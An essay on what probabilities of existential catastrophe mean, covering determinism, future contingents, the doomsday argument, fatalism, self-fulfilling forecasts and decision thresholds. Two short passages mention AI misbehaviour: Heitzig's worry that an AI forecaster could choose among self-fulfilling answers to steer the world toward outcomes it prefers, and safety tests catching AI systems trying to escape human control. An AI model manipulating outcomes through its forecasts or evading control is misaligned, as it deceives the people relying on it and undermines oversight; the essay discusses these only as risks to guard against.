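The dispute continues. In *Chance in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics*, Frigg (2008) raised two objections to Loewer's proposal and concluded that the only way to answer them was to treat the probabilities as facts about knowledge. Frigg later became more optimistic. In *The best Humean system for statistical mechanics*, Frigg and Hoefer (2015) present their own theory of chance, on which the conflict with determinism is only apparent. Part of the disagreement may be about the word "chance". *A subjectivist's guide to deterministic chance*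 defends deterministic chances, but according to the paper, opponents would probably accept much of what it claims about coins if it were rephrased.

Forecasters of existential catastrophe mostly don't need to settle this argument, because the probabilities they announce are credences either way. Suppose Loewer is right, and the large-scale facts about today's world give a catastrophe some chance between 0 and 1. Nobody can calculate that chance from the physics of the early universe, so a forecaster's 20% would be her weighted average over the values it might have, such as 3% or 70%. If Schaffer is right, the chance is either 0 or 1, and her 20% is a weighted average of those two values.

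### The sea battle

Now suppose determinism is false. Lewis pictures the world as a tree, with the past as its single trunk and the possible futures as its branches. A catastrophe happens on some branches and not on others, and nothing yet settles which branch humanity will take.

In chapter 9 of *On Interpretation*, Aristotle asked whether it can already be true today that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. Philosophers call such claims future contingents, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* defines as sentences about future events that can occur or not occur. MacFarlane lists four views of "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" and "there will be no sea battle tomorrow":

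- One of them is already true, and which one depends on what actually happens.
- One of them is true, but it is indeterminate which.
- Neither is true and neither is false.
- Both are false.

The simplest view for a forecaster is that a prediction about the future is already true or false, though nobody knows which. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2019) calls people who hold this view Ockhamists, after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. They can understand a 20% probability of catastrophe as a credence in the prediction that one will happen. They don't have to accept determinism, because a prediction can be true without anything in the present making it come true.

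In *The Open Future*, Todd (2021) argues that "there will be a battle" and "there will not be a battle" are both false if nothing about the present settles whether a battle will happen. He assumes that determinism is false and that future events don't exist yet, so he sees nothing else that could make either prediction true. On his account, "there will be a battle" is true only if a battle happens in every future that is still causally possible.

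Todd distinguishes "it is not the case that there will be a battle", which only denies a prediction, from "there will be no battle", which makes one. If humanity's fate is still open, he can therefore reject both "humanity will be extinct by 2100" and "humanity will not be extinct by 2100" without contradicting himself.

### How can anyone give 20% to a false claim?

A person who is sure that a claim is false should give it a credence of 0, and Todd accepts this for future contingents. But ordinary forecasts seem reasonable. In *Selection Function Semantics for Will*, Cariani and Santorio imagine that Cynthia chooses between two baseball caps each day by tossing a fair coin. A 50% credence in "Cynthia will wear a Warriors cap" is surely allowed, even though nothing yet settles which cap she will wear.

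In *On The Open Future*, Todd separates the probability of an event from the probability of the claim that it will happen. A sea battle tomorrow might have a probability of 0.7 while the claim that there will be one has a probability of 0. To make this easier to accept, he imagines an all-knowing God who could know that a battle has a 0.7 chance without expecting one, because there is no fact yet to expect. Todd admits that this is strange but thinks it is coherent.

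MacFarlane has two objections, the first of which is about language. If "it will probably rain" doesn't mean that "it will rain" is probably true, it must be an idiom, like "kick the bucket". People who knew "will" and "probably" would still have to learn what they mean together, but nobody seems to need to. The idiom would also have to cover sentences that mix past and future, such as "It's likely that either it rained yesterday or it will rain tomorrow".

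His other objection is that Todd explains an event's probability by the world's tendency to produce it, but many credences don't describe such tendencies. Someone who knows that a coin is biased, but not which way, may give heads 50% even though she is sure that the coin's tendency to land heads isn't 50%. This matters for existential risk because much of a forecaster's uncertainty is about facts that already exist, such as how hard it is to control advanced AI.

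In *Précis of The Open Future*, Todd concedes that his explanation was too objective, or at best covered only part of the matter. Lewis's averaging rule could supply some of what is missing. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to extinction by 2100 being already unavoidable, 45% to its being already impossible, and 50% to its being open with a chance of 30%. Her probability for extinction is

$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.45 \times 0 + 0.50 \times 0.30 = 0.20$$

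On Todd's view, the forecaster should have only 5% credence in the sentence "humanity will be extinct by 2100", because it is true only if extinction is already unavoidable. She should have 45% credence in "humanity will not be extinct by 2100" and 50% credence that both sentences are false.

The averaging doesn't answer the objection from language, and Todd calls the problem of credence a terrible one that he doesn't really know how to solve. He argues that his rivals are no better off, because it seems just as odd to be confident in a prediction that is neither true nor false. Some philosophers think that "the King of France is bald" is neither true nor false, since France has no king, and nobody who agrees would give it a 20% probability. MacFarlane replies that calling a prediction untrue today doesn't commit him to saying that the event won't happen, or even to denying the prediction,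 but Todd doesn't see how that helps.

Other philosophers have tried to explain what such a credence could be. Williams (2008), in *Aristotelian indeterminacy and the open future*, considers treating opinions about the future as beliefs about a kind of fiction, but finds major obstacles. Iacona and Iaquinto (2021), in *Credible Futures*, distinguish what is true about the future from what is reasonable to believe about it, and base reasonable belief on probability.

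None of this prevents anyone from using a forecast. Todd discusses the logician Arthur Prior's worry that a bookmaker could refuse to pay out on a winning horse because "this horse will win" was false when the customer placed the bet. The parties can avoid the problem by agreeing that the bookmaker pays if the horse wins. Similarly, a forecaster who accepts Todd's view can say "the probability of extinction by 2100 is 20%" without using the word "will". People deciding on a precaution need to know how probable the catastrophe is, and they can do without a theory of when sentences about it become true.

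### When every outcome happens

Quantum mechanics is the usual reason for doubting determinism, but Loewer points out that it also has deterministic versions. In the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, a quantum event with two possible results produces both, each on its own branch of reality. Unlike Todd's branches, which describe what could happen, these are all real. Physicists calculate each branch's weight by squaring the size of a number called its amplitude, so a branch with an amplitude of about 0.45 has a weight of 0.2.

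A 20% chance of an outcome would then mean that it happens on branches with 20% of the total weight. But every outcome is certain to happen somewhere, so it is hard to explain why anyone should treat these weights as probabilities. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace have argued that a rational person who expects to branch must value each outcome in proportion to its weight when she makes decisions. Critics reply that their assumptions already contain the conclusion. Another approach uses an observer's uncertainty just after a measurement. Until she looks at the result, she doesn't know which branch she is on, and she can use the weights as her credences about that.

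If the weights do work as probabilities, most decisions stay the same. A precaution that would have cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10% now cuts the weight of the branches with a catastrophe by the same amount, so its expected value is unchanged. Humanity is nearly certain to survive on some branch, but that is a reason for less urgency only if all we care about is that there are survivors somewhere. The people on the other branches still die, and their deaths matter no less because others survive.

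It would also be a mistake to read a forecaster's 20% as the share of branches that end in catastrophe. She might give 20% to the possibility that nobody can control advanced AI, in which case nearly every branch that builds it ends in disaster. She would then expect catastrophe on either almost all branches or almost none, and would have no reason to believe that humanity is safe on 80% of them.

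### The doomsday argument

Whether the future is open may also affect the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity will die out soon. The physicist Brandon Carter devised it, and the philosopher John Leslie defended it at length in *The End of the World* (1996). Suppose an urn contains either 10 numbered tickets or 1,000, and you draw number 7. That result is a hundred times as likely if there are 10 tickets, so you should become much more confident that there are 10.

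The argument treats your place in the order of human births as a ticket. About 100 billion people have lived so far. Imagine that the total will eventually be either 200 billion, because humanity dies out fairly soon, or 200 trillion. If you could equally well have been any of these people, your place near number 100 billion is a thousand times as likely on the smaller total. Someone who started with a 5% credence in the smaller total should then move to

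$$\frac{0.05 \times 1000}{0.05 \times 1000 + 0.95 \times 1} \approx 0.98$$

Many philosophers reject this. A common reply is that if there are a thousand times as many people, you were also a thousand times as likely to exist, which would cancel the effect exactly. Defenders answer that this reply wrongly treats people as if they had been waiting to be born.

Leslie himself thought that indeterminism would weaken the doomsday argument. The argument treats you as a random draw from all the people who will ever live, like a ticket drawn from an urn. An urn holds a definite number of tickets before you draw, but if the length of human history depends on events that nothing yet settles, there isn't yet a definite number of people. The Principal Principle gives his claim some support. Your place in the order of births is a fact about the past, and Lewis generally counts such facts as admissible.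 So if you somehow knew that the chance of early extinction was 5%, you should still give it a probability of 5%, whatever your place.

One objection is that this makes too much depend on timing. Suppose a coin toss decides whether humanity ends soon or lasts for millions of years. In one version, someone tossed the coin yesterday and hid the result. In the other, someone will toss it tomorrow. People alive today know equally little about the result in both versions, and they would exist whichever way the coin landed. It seems odd that their place in history should be powerful evidence of the result in the first version and no evidence in the second.

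Even if Leslie is right, indeterminism would weaken the doomsday argument only for the part of a forecast that depends on unsettled events. Whether a certain virus could kill everyone, for example, is already a fact about biology. If the argument works at all, it can still give people reason to be more pessimistic about facts like that.

### If the outcome is fixed, why bother?

Aristotle worried that if predictions were already true, people would have no reason to deliberate or take trouble over anything. Cicero reports a full version of this reasoning in *De Fato* (44 BC), where he calls it the idle argument because anyone who followed it would do nothing. His example is a sick man deciding whether to call a doctor. Applied to a catastrophe, the argument runs:

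1. Either humanity will suffer a catastrophe or it won't.
2. If it will, it will suffer one whether or not people take precautions.
3. If it won't, it will avoid one whether or not people take precautions.
4. So there is no point in taking precautions.

The conclusion is fatalism, the view that what will happen will happen whatever anyone does. Cicero also gives the reply of Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC who believed that fate determines everything. Chrysippus pointed out that some outcomes are fated only together with the actions that lead to them. If Laius is fated to have a son, it doesn't follow that he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he must be fated to have an opponent. A sick man can likewise be fated to call a doctor and to recover because he did. (The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy has even proposed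 that people think of a catastrophe as fixed in order to prevent it.)

Michael Dummett's *Bringing About the Past* (1964) gives a wartime example of the same mistake. During an air raid on London, a man decides not to go to the shelter. He reasons that either a bomb will kill him or it won't. If it will, the shelter won't help, and if it won't, he doesn't need it. He doesn't mention determinism, only the fact that he will either die or survive.

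The idle argument goes wrong in its use of "if". Suppose the man goes to the shelter and survives. In a very weak sense used by logicians, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. In that sense, "if he stays out, he will survive" and "if he stays out, he will die" are both true, so neither helps him decide. To show that the shelter is useless, he would need to know that he *would* have survived outside it, and that doesn't follow from the fact that he survives. Steps 2 and 3 of the argument rely on the same faulty inference, so one can accept step 1, as an Ockhamist or a determinist would, and still reject the conclusion.

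A forecast can show what determinism leaves room for. Imagine that a forecaster's evidence leaves open 100 equally likely worlds, all of them deterministic. In each, the past has fixed both whether people take a certain precaution and whether a catastrophe follows:

| Kind of world | People take the precaution | People don't take it |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe would happen either way | 5 worlds, catastrophe | 5 worlds, catastrophe |
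| Humanity would be safe either way | 35 worlds, safe | 35 worlds, safe |
| The precaution makes the difference | 10 worlds, safe | 10 worlds, catastrophe |

A catastrophe happens in 20 of the 100 worlds, so she gives it a probability of 20%. In the 50 worlds where people take the precaution, it happens in 5, or 10%. In the 50 where they don't, it happens in 15, or 30%. The future is fixed in all 100 worlds, yet the precaution prevents a catastrophe in 10 of the worlds where people take it and would have prevented a catastrophe in 10 of the worlds where they don't.

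Philosophers disagree about whether people could have chosen otherwise if the future is already fixed, and whether they deserve blame for their choices. This dispute doesn't make precautions any less effective, because preventing harm doesn't require free will, as a fire sprinkler shows.

A fatalist has to claim that the bottom row of the table is empty. It may be empty for some threats. People in 1800, for example, could have done nothing about a large asteroid. But to find out, we have to study the threat and what people can do about it. We can't work out which row we are in from knowing that the future is fixed.

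## Can one forecast an outcome that depends on how people respond?

A forecaster can have several probabilities for the same catastrophe, depending on what she assumes people will do about it. In the example with 100 possible worlds, she gave 20% overall, 30% if people don't take the precaution and 10% if they do. Discussions of existential risk often mix up three such figures:

- the risk if nobody does anything new
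- the risk if people adopt a named policy
- the unconditional risk, averaged over everything people might do

### Which of these is Ord's one in six?

Toby Ord's one in six is an average over responses. He explains in *The Precipice* that he allowed for substantial efforts to reduce the risks as they grow. If he had assumed "business as usual", meaning that concern and spending stay at today's level, his figure would have been about one in three. In his image, humanity was heading for Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and he expects people to remove one of them before anyone pulls the trigger. (Business as usual still includes the precautions people already take. If they abandoned those, the risk could be higher than one in three.)

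To see how the figures fit together, suppose that the only possible new response is a treaty, which has a two in three chance of being signed and would cut the risk to one in twelve. The average is then

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{12} = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

The forecast of one in six already includes the chance that people respond. Someone who hears only that figure could easily lower it further because people are bound to respond, which would count the response twice. The treaty lowers the risk by 25 percentage points, from one in three without it to one in twelve with it. Someone who compared one in twelve with the overall one in six would wrongly conclude that the treaty lowers the risk by only about 8 points.

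In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss devices on AI chips that would let countries check whether others are keeping to an agreement on AI. To work out when a country would gain by secretly breaking the agreement and starting a race, they needed the probability that an uncontrolled race would end in catastrophe. They started from the AI researchers' median of 5% in the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. That figure already allows for the possibility that countries will coordinate, so they reasoned that the risk without coordination must be higher. They also thought the researchers had probably left out other disasters that a race could cause, such as a war between great powers. They settled on a probability of at least 10%.

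Removing the possibility of coordination would double the survey figure only under a strong assumption. If coordination had a 20% chance of happening and would eliminate the risk, an overall risk of 5% would imply a risk of 0.05 / 0.80, or about 6%, without it. Reaching 10% this way would require a 50% chance of coordination that eliminates the risk, so much of the increase probably has to come from the other disasters. Using 10% instead of 5% makes only a modest difference to the result. If winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and losing is worth nothing, a country gains by breaking the agreement only if its chance of winning is above 74% with the 10% figure, or 70% with the 5% figure.

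Even a forecast for a named policy can mean either the risk in those cases where people adopt the policy or the risk that would result from adopting it. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. A treaty would halve the risk either way, from 40% to 20% if control is hard and from 4% to 2% if it is easy. Governments have a 90% chance of signing if control is hard, because they will see the danger, and a 10% chance if it is easy. The risk given that they sign is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2%, or about 18%. The risk given that they don't is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 4%, or about 8%. The treaty looks harmful because governments mostly sign it when control is hard. Someone deciding whether to support it should compare the risk if governments signed it in both cases, 11%, with the risk if they signed it in neither, 22%.

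### Forecasts that change the outcome

People usually publish warnings hoping that others will act on them, and acting on them changes the risk. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made economic forecasting impossible, because people would react to any authoritative forecast and make it wrong. Twenty years later the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which the reaction makes a forecast right. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers hear it is about to fail and withdraw their money.

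Two papers from 1954 answered Morgenstern. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) considered the price of a commodity, which depends partly on the price suppliers expect. The political scientist Herbert Simon considered elections, where a published poll may attract voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog. Both papers examined whether a forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for their reaction and publish a figure that is still right after everyone has read it.

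They proved that such a figure exists if people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of the proof. Let *R*(*p*) be the true probability of the event after somebody publishes the forecast *p*. The forecast comes true as stated if

$$R(p) = p$$

A square graph can show *R*, with the published forecast along the bottom, the resulting probability up the side, and a diagonal line where the two are equal. The curve for *R* starts on or above the diagonal, because no probability is below 0, and ends on or below it, because none is above 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. The forecast at that point is stable, because publishing it makes the resulting probability equal to the forecast.

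Suppose that the risk of some catastrophe is 40% when nobody is worried, and that publishing a forecast *p* changes it to

$$R(p) = 0.4 - 0.5p$$

(Above 80% the formula would give a negative number, so take the risk there to be zero.)

| Published forecast | True risk after people react |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 26.7% | 26.7% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 80% | 0% |

Suppose the risk is 40% before any forecast is published, and each percentage point in a published forecast leads people to reduce the risk by half a point. A forecast of 40% then lowers the risk to 20%. If the forecaster corrects her forecast to 20%, people relax and the risk rises to 30%. Further corrections take it to 25% and then 27.5%, with each error half the size of the one before. The only forecast that matches the resulting risk is the solution of *p* = 0.4 − 0.5*p*, which is 0.4 / 1.5, or about 27%.

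When people react more strongly, repeated correction may never reach the stable forecast. Suppose that publishing a forecast *p* makes the risk *R*(*p*) = 0.9 − 1.5*p*, so the stable forecast is 36%. If a forecaster starts by publishing 40%, the risk becomes 30%. Publishing 30% then makes it 45%, and publishing 45% makes it 22.5%, so her errors keep growing.

Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster also has to know how far people will believe her. Suppose people in the first example react only half as strongly as she expects. She publishes 27%, but the true risk is 33%, and the stable forecast would have been 32%. An economist might learn how people react from years of prices, but with extinction, nobody can observe the outcome of one forecast and then adjust the next.

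The stable forecast may not be the best one to publish. In the first example, a forecast of 27% is accurate but leaves a 27% risk, while a false forecast of 80% would eliminate the risk. This gives a forecaster who cares about the outcome a reason to exaggerate, but people who suspect her of exaggerating then have reason to ignore her.

### When no forecast comes true, or several do

The 1954 proof fails if a small change in the forecast can abruptly change how people respond. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of policymakers who order social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. There will be few cases if they order it and many if they don't, so no forecast can be accurate. A forecast of 90%, for example, leads to few cases, and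 a forecast of 10% leads to many.

A forecaster of catastrophe could also have no correct forecast to publish. Suppose a government will ban a technology if the published risk is 10% or more, and the risk is 1% with the ban and 20% without it. Any forecast of 10% or more makes the risk 1%, and any lower forecast makes it 20%, so no published forecast is correct. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that this can happen even without a sudden change in policy. In an otherwise well-behaved model of an economy, a correct public prediction can fail to exist unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

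*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasters can stay calibrated over many cases by choosing partly at random what to publish, even when a small change in the forecast abruptly changes how people respond. In the example of the ban, they could publish 10% about 53% of the time and 9.9% the rest of the time. The true risk would average about 10%, in line with the forecasts, but in each case it would be either 1% or 20%. Perdomo warns that such calibrated forecasts can be very poor guides to what will happen. If an event can happen only once, there are also no other cases to average over.

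When people do what they expect others to do, any of several forecasts can come true. Palacio-Vera calls such people "trackers", and a bank run is the typical result. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect from others, like drivers who avoid a road because they think it will be busy. Countries might be trackers if each will keep to an AI treaty only when it expects the rest to do so. A forecast that the treaty will hold would then encourage them to comply, and a forecast that it will collapse would encourage each of them to break it first, so either forecast could be right if everyone believed it.

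*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an AI system how likely her company is to succeed, and whose investors will also read the answer. Because their reaction affects the company's chances, a forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would be correct once announced, although 80% is unstable. The evidence doesn't determine which of these to announce, so an AI system that picks one is partly deciding what happens to the company. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to pick whichever answer leads to the world it prefers. He proposes that it instead report a set of probabilities, calculated by a rule that people set in advance.

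A forecast can pull the outcome towards itself and still leave only one forecast that would be accurate once published. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models this pull as a weighted average of the forecast and the original probability. If the original probability is 10% and people's reactions move it halfway towards the published forecast, publishing 50% produces a probability of 30%. Only a forecast of 10% matches the probability it produces. For several forecasts to do so, people have to react much more strongly, over at least part of the range.

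Boeken and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for outcomes that depend on how people respond. Their Covid forecaster can say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it, and she will be right whatever the policymakers do. Climate scientists forecast this way when they project temperatures for different levels of emissions. The method works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the responses it lists. A warning that the risk of catastrophe is 20% without a ban and 1% with one might also convince a rival government that the technology is powerful enough to be worth racing for, which could make both figures too low.

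One could also ask for the probability on the assumption that nobody hears the answer. Heitzig objects that anyone who has read the answer knows this assumption is false. That is a good objection if the founder wants to know what will happen to her company. But the figure is still useful as a baseline. In the first example it is 40%, the risk people would face if they ignored the warning.

### Can you predict your own decision?

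An outsider can easily assign a two in three probability to a president signing a treaty. People disagree about whether the president can assign a probability to her own signing while she is still deciding.

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that a person can't assign probabilities to the actions she is choosing between. Spohn argued in 1977 that a model of her decision should not include such probabilities. One argument for this view uses bets. Suppose somebody offers the president a ticket that pays £100 if she signs. If she doesn't much mind whether she signs, she could pay £99 for the ticket and then sign to collect. She would pay that much because she can make herself win, so the price doesn't measure how likely she thought she was to sign before anyone offered her the bet.

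Levi argued that someone deciding whether to sign must treat both signing and refusing as things she might really do. Suppose she is certain that she will choose rationally and that signing is the only rational choice. Then she must be certain that she will sign, so refusing is no longer a possibility for her and she has nothing left to decide. Levi concluded that people cannot predict their own choice while they are deliberating about it.

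In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek argues against Levi that a deliberating person can assign probabilities to her own actions. The trouble with the bet shows only that betting is a bad way to measure some credences, and the president may still have them. Bets on extinction don't work either, yet people have opinions about extinction. Levi's argument also requires the president to be certain that she will choose rationally. If she is only 95% sure, refusing remains possible.

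Hájek seems to be right that people can predict their own choices while deliberating. A man who has stopped drinking can think, while deciding whether to go to a bar, that he would probably give in there, and he may stay away for that reason. But Levi and Spohn are right to keep such predictions out of the reasons for a choice. If the president thinks "I'll probably sign, so the risk is only one in six", that doesn't help her decide whether she should sign. She needs to compare the risk without the treaty, which is one in three, to the risk with it, which is one in twelve.

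Most forecasters of existential catastrophe avoid the difficulty because they are predicting other people's decisions. It becomes serious for the people who make those decisions. If a head of government asks her advisers how likely humanity is to survive, the answer depends partly on what she does next.

### Is p(doom) fatalistic?

People often object that p(doom) presents a choice as a fixed fact. "There's a 50% chance that AI will kill us" sounds like a measurement of something outside human control, even though governments and AI companies could greatly change that chance.

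A low figure can also hide how much the risk depends on what people choose to do. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 60% if companies rush to build superintelligence and 2% if they slow down, and she is 95% sure they will slow down. Her overall probability is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 2%, or about 5%. She believes that rushing would be extremely dangerous, but people who hear only "5%" may think she sees little need for caution. If enough people take it that way, the companies may rush after all.

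Some defenders of p(doom) reply that one person's influence is too small to change the estimate meaningfully. Even the best or worst thing an ordinary person could do might change the probability of catastrophe by less than 0.01 percentage points. She can therefore forecast everyone else's decisions as she would the weather, and her estimate of 50% will stay at 50% whatever she decides.

This is a good reply to the claim that she can't have a meaningful probability. It doesn't help the head of a leading AI company, whose decisions might move the risk by several points. It also leaves out collective effects. If ten million people hear "50%" and give up, their combined reaction may matter, even though none of them alone could have noticeably changed the figure.

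People may take the number to mean that efforts are pointless, though that inference repeats the idle argument. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction system, warns that a gloomy forecast could cause panic or resignation and so help make itself true. It recommends presenting several scenarios and wording forecasts conditionally, starting with "if no action is taken". Someone who says "50% overall, but 70% if companies race and 10% if governments stop them" has answered most of the objection. Her figures also imply that she considers a race more likely than not, since otherwise the overall figure would be 40% or less.

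### Jonas and the prophecy of doom

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that people deciding about powerful technologies should give more weight to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of bliss. Evolution proceeds in small steps and can tolerate mistakes, but technology takes large steps, and people may not get a chance to correct an error that affects the whole planet. Jonas also thought that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence for the sake of improvements it could live without.

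His rule is about how to use forecasts and gives a forecaster no reason to raise her own. If she published 10% when her evidence supported 5%, and a government then gave her warning extra weight, they would apply the same caution twice. Like the one percent doctrine, the rule also gives little guidance when there are prophecies of doom on both sides of a decision.

### Dupuy's fixed catastrophe

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher influenced by Jonas, goes further in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002; roughly, "For an enlightened doomsaying"). He thinks people often know a catastrophe is coming but don't really believe it. As long as they see it as one possible future among many, it doesn't seem real enough to act on. He proposes that they regard it as their actual, fixed future, so that they will be frightened enough to avert it.

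Dupuy connects this with a way of thinking he calls projected time. Ordinarily we think of the past as fixed and the future as branching. In projected time, people treat the future as fixed and adjust their present actions to it. A government might announce a plan for economic growth, and businesses that believe it might invest enough to make it come true. The future they expect has to be one that their reactions will produce, which is the same condition as *R*(*p*) = *p*.

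A forecast that catastrophe is certain doesn't meet that condition if people avert the catastrophe. If they prevent it because they believe it is certain, their belief was false, and if it happens anyway, their belief was true but didn't help them prevent it. The belief would also be hard to hold, because anyone who adopts it on Dupuy's advice hopes it will turn out false.

Dupuy recognizes this difficulty and also finds it in nuclear deterrence. If the threat of nuclear war were certain to prevent nuclear war, then nuclear war would not be part of the future and there would be nothing to fear. He proposes leaving a small uncertainty, so that the catastrophe remains in the future with a very small weight and people keep avoiding it because they know they might fail.

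This version can be coherent. Suppose the risk is 40% when people think there is none, and 1% when they think it is 1%. A forecast of 1% is then stable, because it remains correct after people believe it and respond. But this is an ordinary forecast of the kind Simon described, and it implies that the catastrophe probably won't happen. Dupuy denies that his small weight is an ordinary probability. He compares it to superposition in quantum physics, with both the catastrophe and its absence belonging to the future. The comparison seems to add little, since people could be just as vigilant if they believed the risk was 1%.

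The proposal makes more sense as an exercise in imagination. Dupuy retells a story by the philosopher Günther Anders in which Noah, tired of being ignored, dresses in mourning and tells a crowd that he is grieving for people who will die tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, so that the story will become false. People can imagine a catastrophe this vividly, and work out what would have prevented it, while still giving it a probability of 20%. Psychologists would have to test whether doing so makes people act or give up, and the answer may differ from person to person.

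### When the catastrophe doesn't happen

Jonas expected that if things turned out well, people would mock those who had raised the alarm. He thought this would be very unfair, because they gave the warning to prevent what it described, and having been wrong may be to their credit.

A forecaster who warns of a catastrophe may not have been wrong if people take precautions and it doesn't happen. Suppose the forecaster gives a catastrophe a 40% probability without precautions and 5% with them, while a sceptic gives it 1% either way. If people take the precautions and nothing happens, that is almost no evidence for either view, because the forecaster had given that outcome 95% and the sceptic 99%. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the forecaster a 49% chance of being right. If people had taken no precautions and nothing had happened, that chance would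 be about 38%.

A risk estimate can fall because people made the world safer, or because they learned it was already safer than they thought. Ord separates the two for climate change. People have reduced the risk by emitting less than they would have under business as usual. Scientists have also found evidence that the temperature is less sensitive to emissions than they had feared, which lowered their estimate of the risk without changing the climate.

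When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, it can be difficult to tell whether people prevented it or the forecast was exaggerated. Before the year 2000, programmers repaired a great deal of software that stored years as two digits, and few serious failures followed. The programmers found real faults, so their repairs must have prevented some trouble. But countries that did much less repair work also had few serious failures, which suggests that the most alarming predictions were exaggerated. With a threat to all of humanity, there may be no such comparison, because everyone would share the same outcome.

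If "the precautions worked" were always an acceptable explanation for why a predicted catastrophe didn't happen, nobody could show that a warning had been mistaken. A forecaster can avoid this problem by saying in advance what she expects with and without the precautions, and what evidence would show that they are making a difference. For example, she might predict that safety tests will regularly catch AI systems trying to escape human control. If good tests keep finding no such attempts, she should lower her estimate of the risk without the tests.

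## How should a probability of catastrophe enter a decision?

The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected value. (Some philosophers reject it when the stakes are extreme or the probabilities tiny.) Suppose that getting through this century is worth *V* and a catastrophe is worth nothing. A precaution that lowers the risk from *p* to *q* then adds

$$(p - q)\,V$$

to the expected value of the future. Lowering a risk from 92% to 90% is worth 0.02*V*, and lowering one from 10% to 9.9% is worth 0.001*V*, a twentieth as much.

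Thinking in ratios can obscure how much a reduction in risk is worth. A commenter on the online essay *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy* claims that cutting a risk from 10% to 1%, or from 99% to 90%, makes the future ten times as valuable in expectation. Only the second cut does so, by raising the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The first raises it by a tenth, from 90% to 99%. The commenter is still right that the two cuts are equally good, because each adds nine percentage points to the chance of survival.

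### A large risk may be hard to reduce

Suppose a billion pounds could lower a 10% risk to 9.99% or a 1% risk to 0.9%. Spending it on the smaller risk would do ten times as much good. To choose between threats, we need to know how much a given effort would reduce each one, which a p(doom) doesn't measure.

The level of a risk can still be a clue to how much an effort will achieve. Imagine a research programme that lowers the odds of catastrophe by a tenth, whatever they were before:

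| Risk before | Risk after | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 47.4% | 2.6 |
| 90% | 89.0% | 1.0 |
| 99% | 98.9% | 0.1 |

On this assumption, the programme does the most good when the outcome is most uncertain. Real efforts may not follow this pattern. For example, someone might put the risk at 99% only because nobody has seriously tried to lower it, and expect the first serious attempt to help a great deal.

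### Thresholds

Many decisions are a plain yes or no. Suppose a risky project brings a gain of 1 if it goes well, and a catastrophe would cost 20. The project is worth stopping if the expected loss is larger than the expected gain:

$$20p > 1 - p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \tfrac{1}{21} \approx 4.8\%$$

Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and someone who puts it at 50% should both stop the project, so they don't have to settle their disagreement first. Someone who puts it at 1% should let the project go ahead. But if the loss from a catastrophe would be 1,000 times the gain from the project, the threshold for stopping drops to about 0.1%, and all three should stop it.

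The *p* in this calculation is the risk that the project adds. If a rival would carry out the same project just as dangerously, stopping it does not reduce the overall risk, however high that risk is.

### Does a precise p(doom) matter?

*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that the exact probability of catastrophe should have little effect on decisions. According to the essay, a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century would already make AI the most important existential risk, and the list of worthwhile safety projects would be much the same at 1% as at 99%.

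The argument works for decisions whose threshold is below 1%. Whether AI deserves serious attention is probably one of them. Before the Harvard event on AI risk, 93% of the 89 people who answered both surveys agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their median estimate of the risk then rose from about 50% to about 70%, but agreement only rose to 96%, as Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nearly all of them were already past whatever threshold they were using. (The share who agreed strongly did rise, from 73% to 85%.)

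The claim about ranking is weaker. Toby Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe at one in six from all threats and one in ten from AI, which leaves about 7% for everything else. If he is right about the other threats but the risk from AI is only 1%, AI accounts for a small part of the total.

One reader of the essay, who works on setting priorities, completely disagreed with it and would rather have a reliable, widely trusted estimate of the probability of catastrophe than billions of dollars for reducing the risk. The reader said that decisions such as how to set budgets, how long to delay a system for safety testing, and whether to race for advanced AI depend on this estimate.

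The amount worth spending to prevent a catastrophe rises with its probability, with no single threshold. A precaution that halves a risk is worth up to 0.5% of everything at stake if the risk is 1%, and up to 25% if the risk is 50%. The essay supports funding every promising safety project at either probability. That makes sense for a donor with more money than good projects, but a government that also has to pay for hospitals can't do the same.

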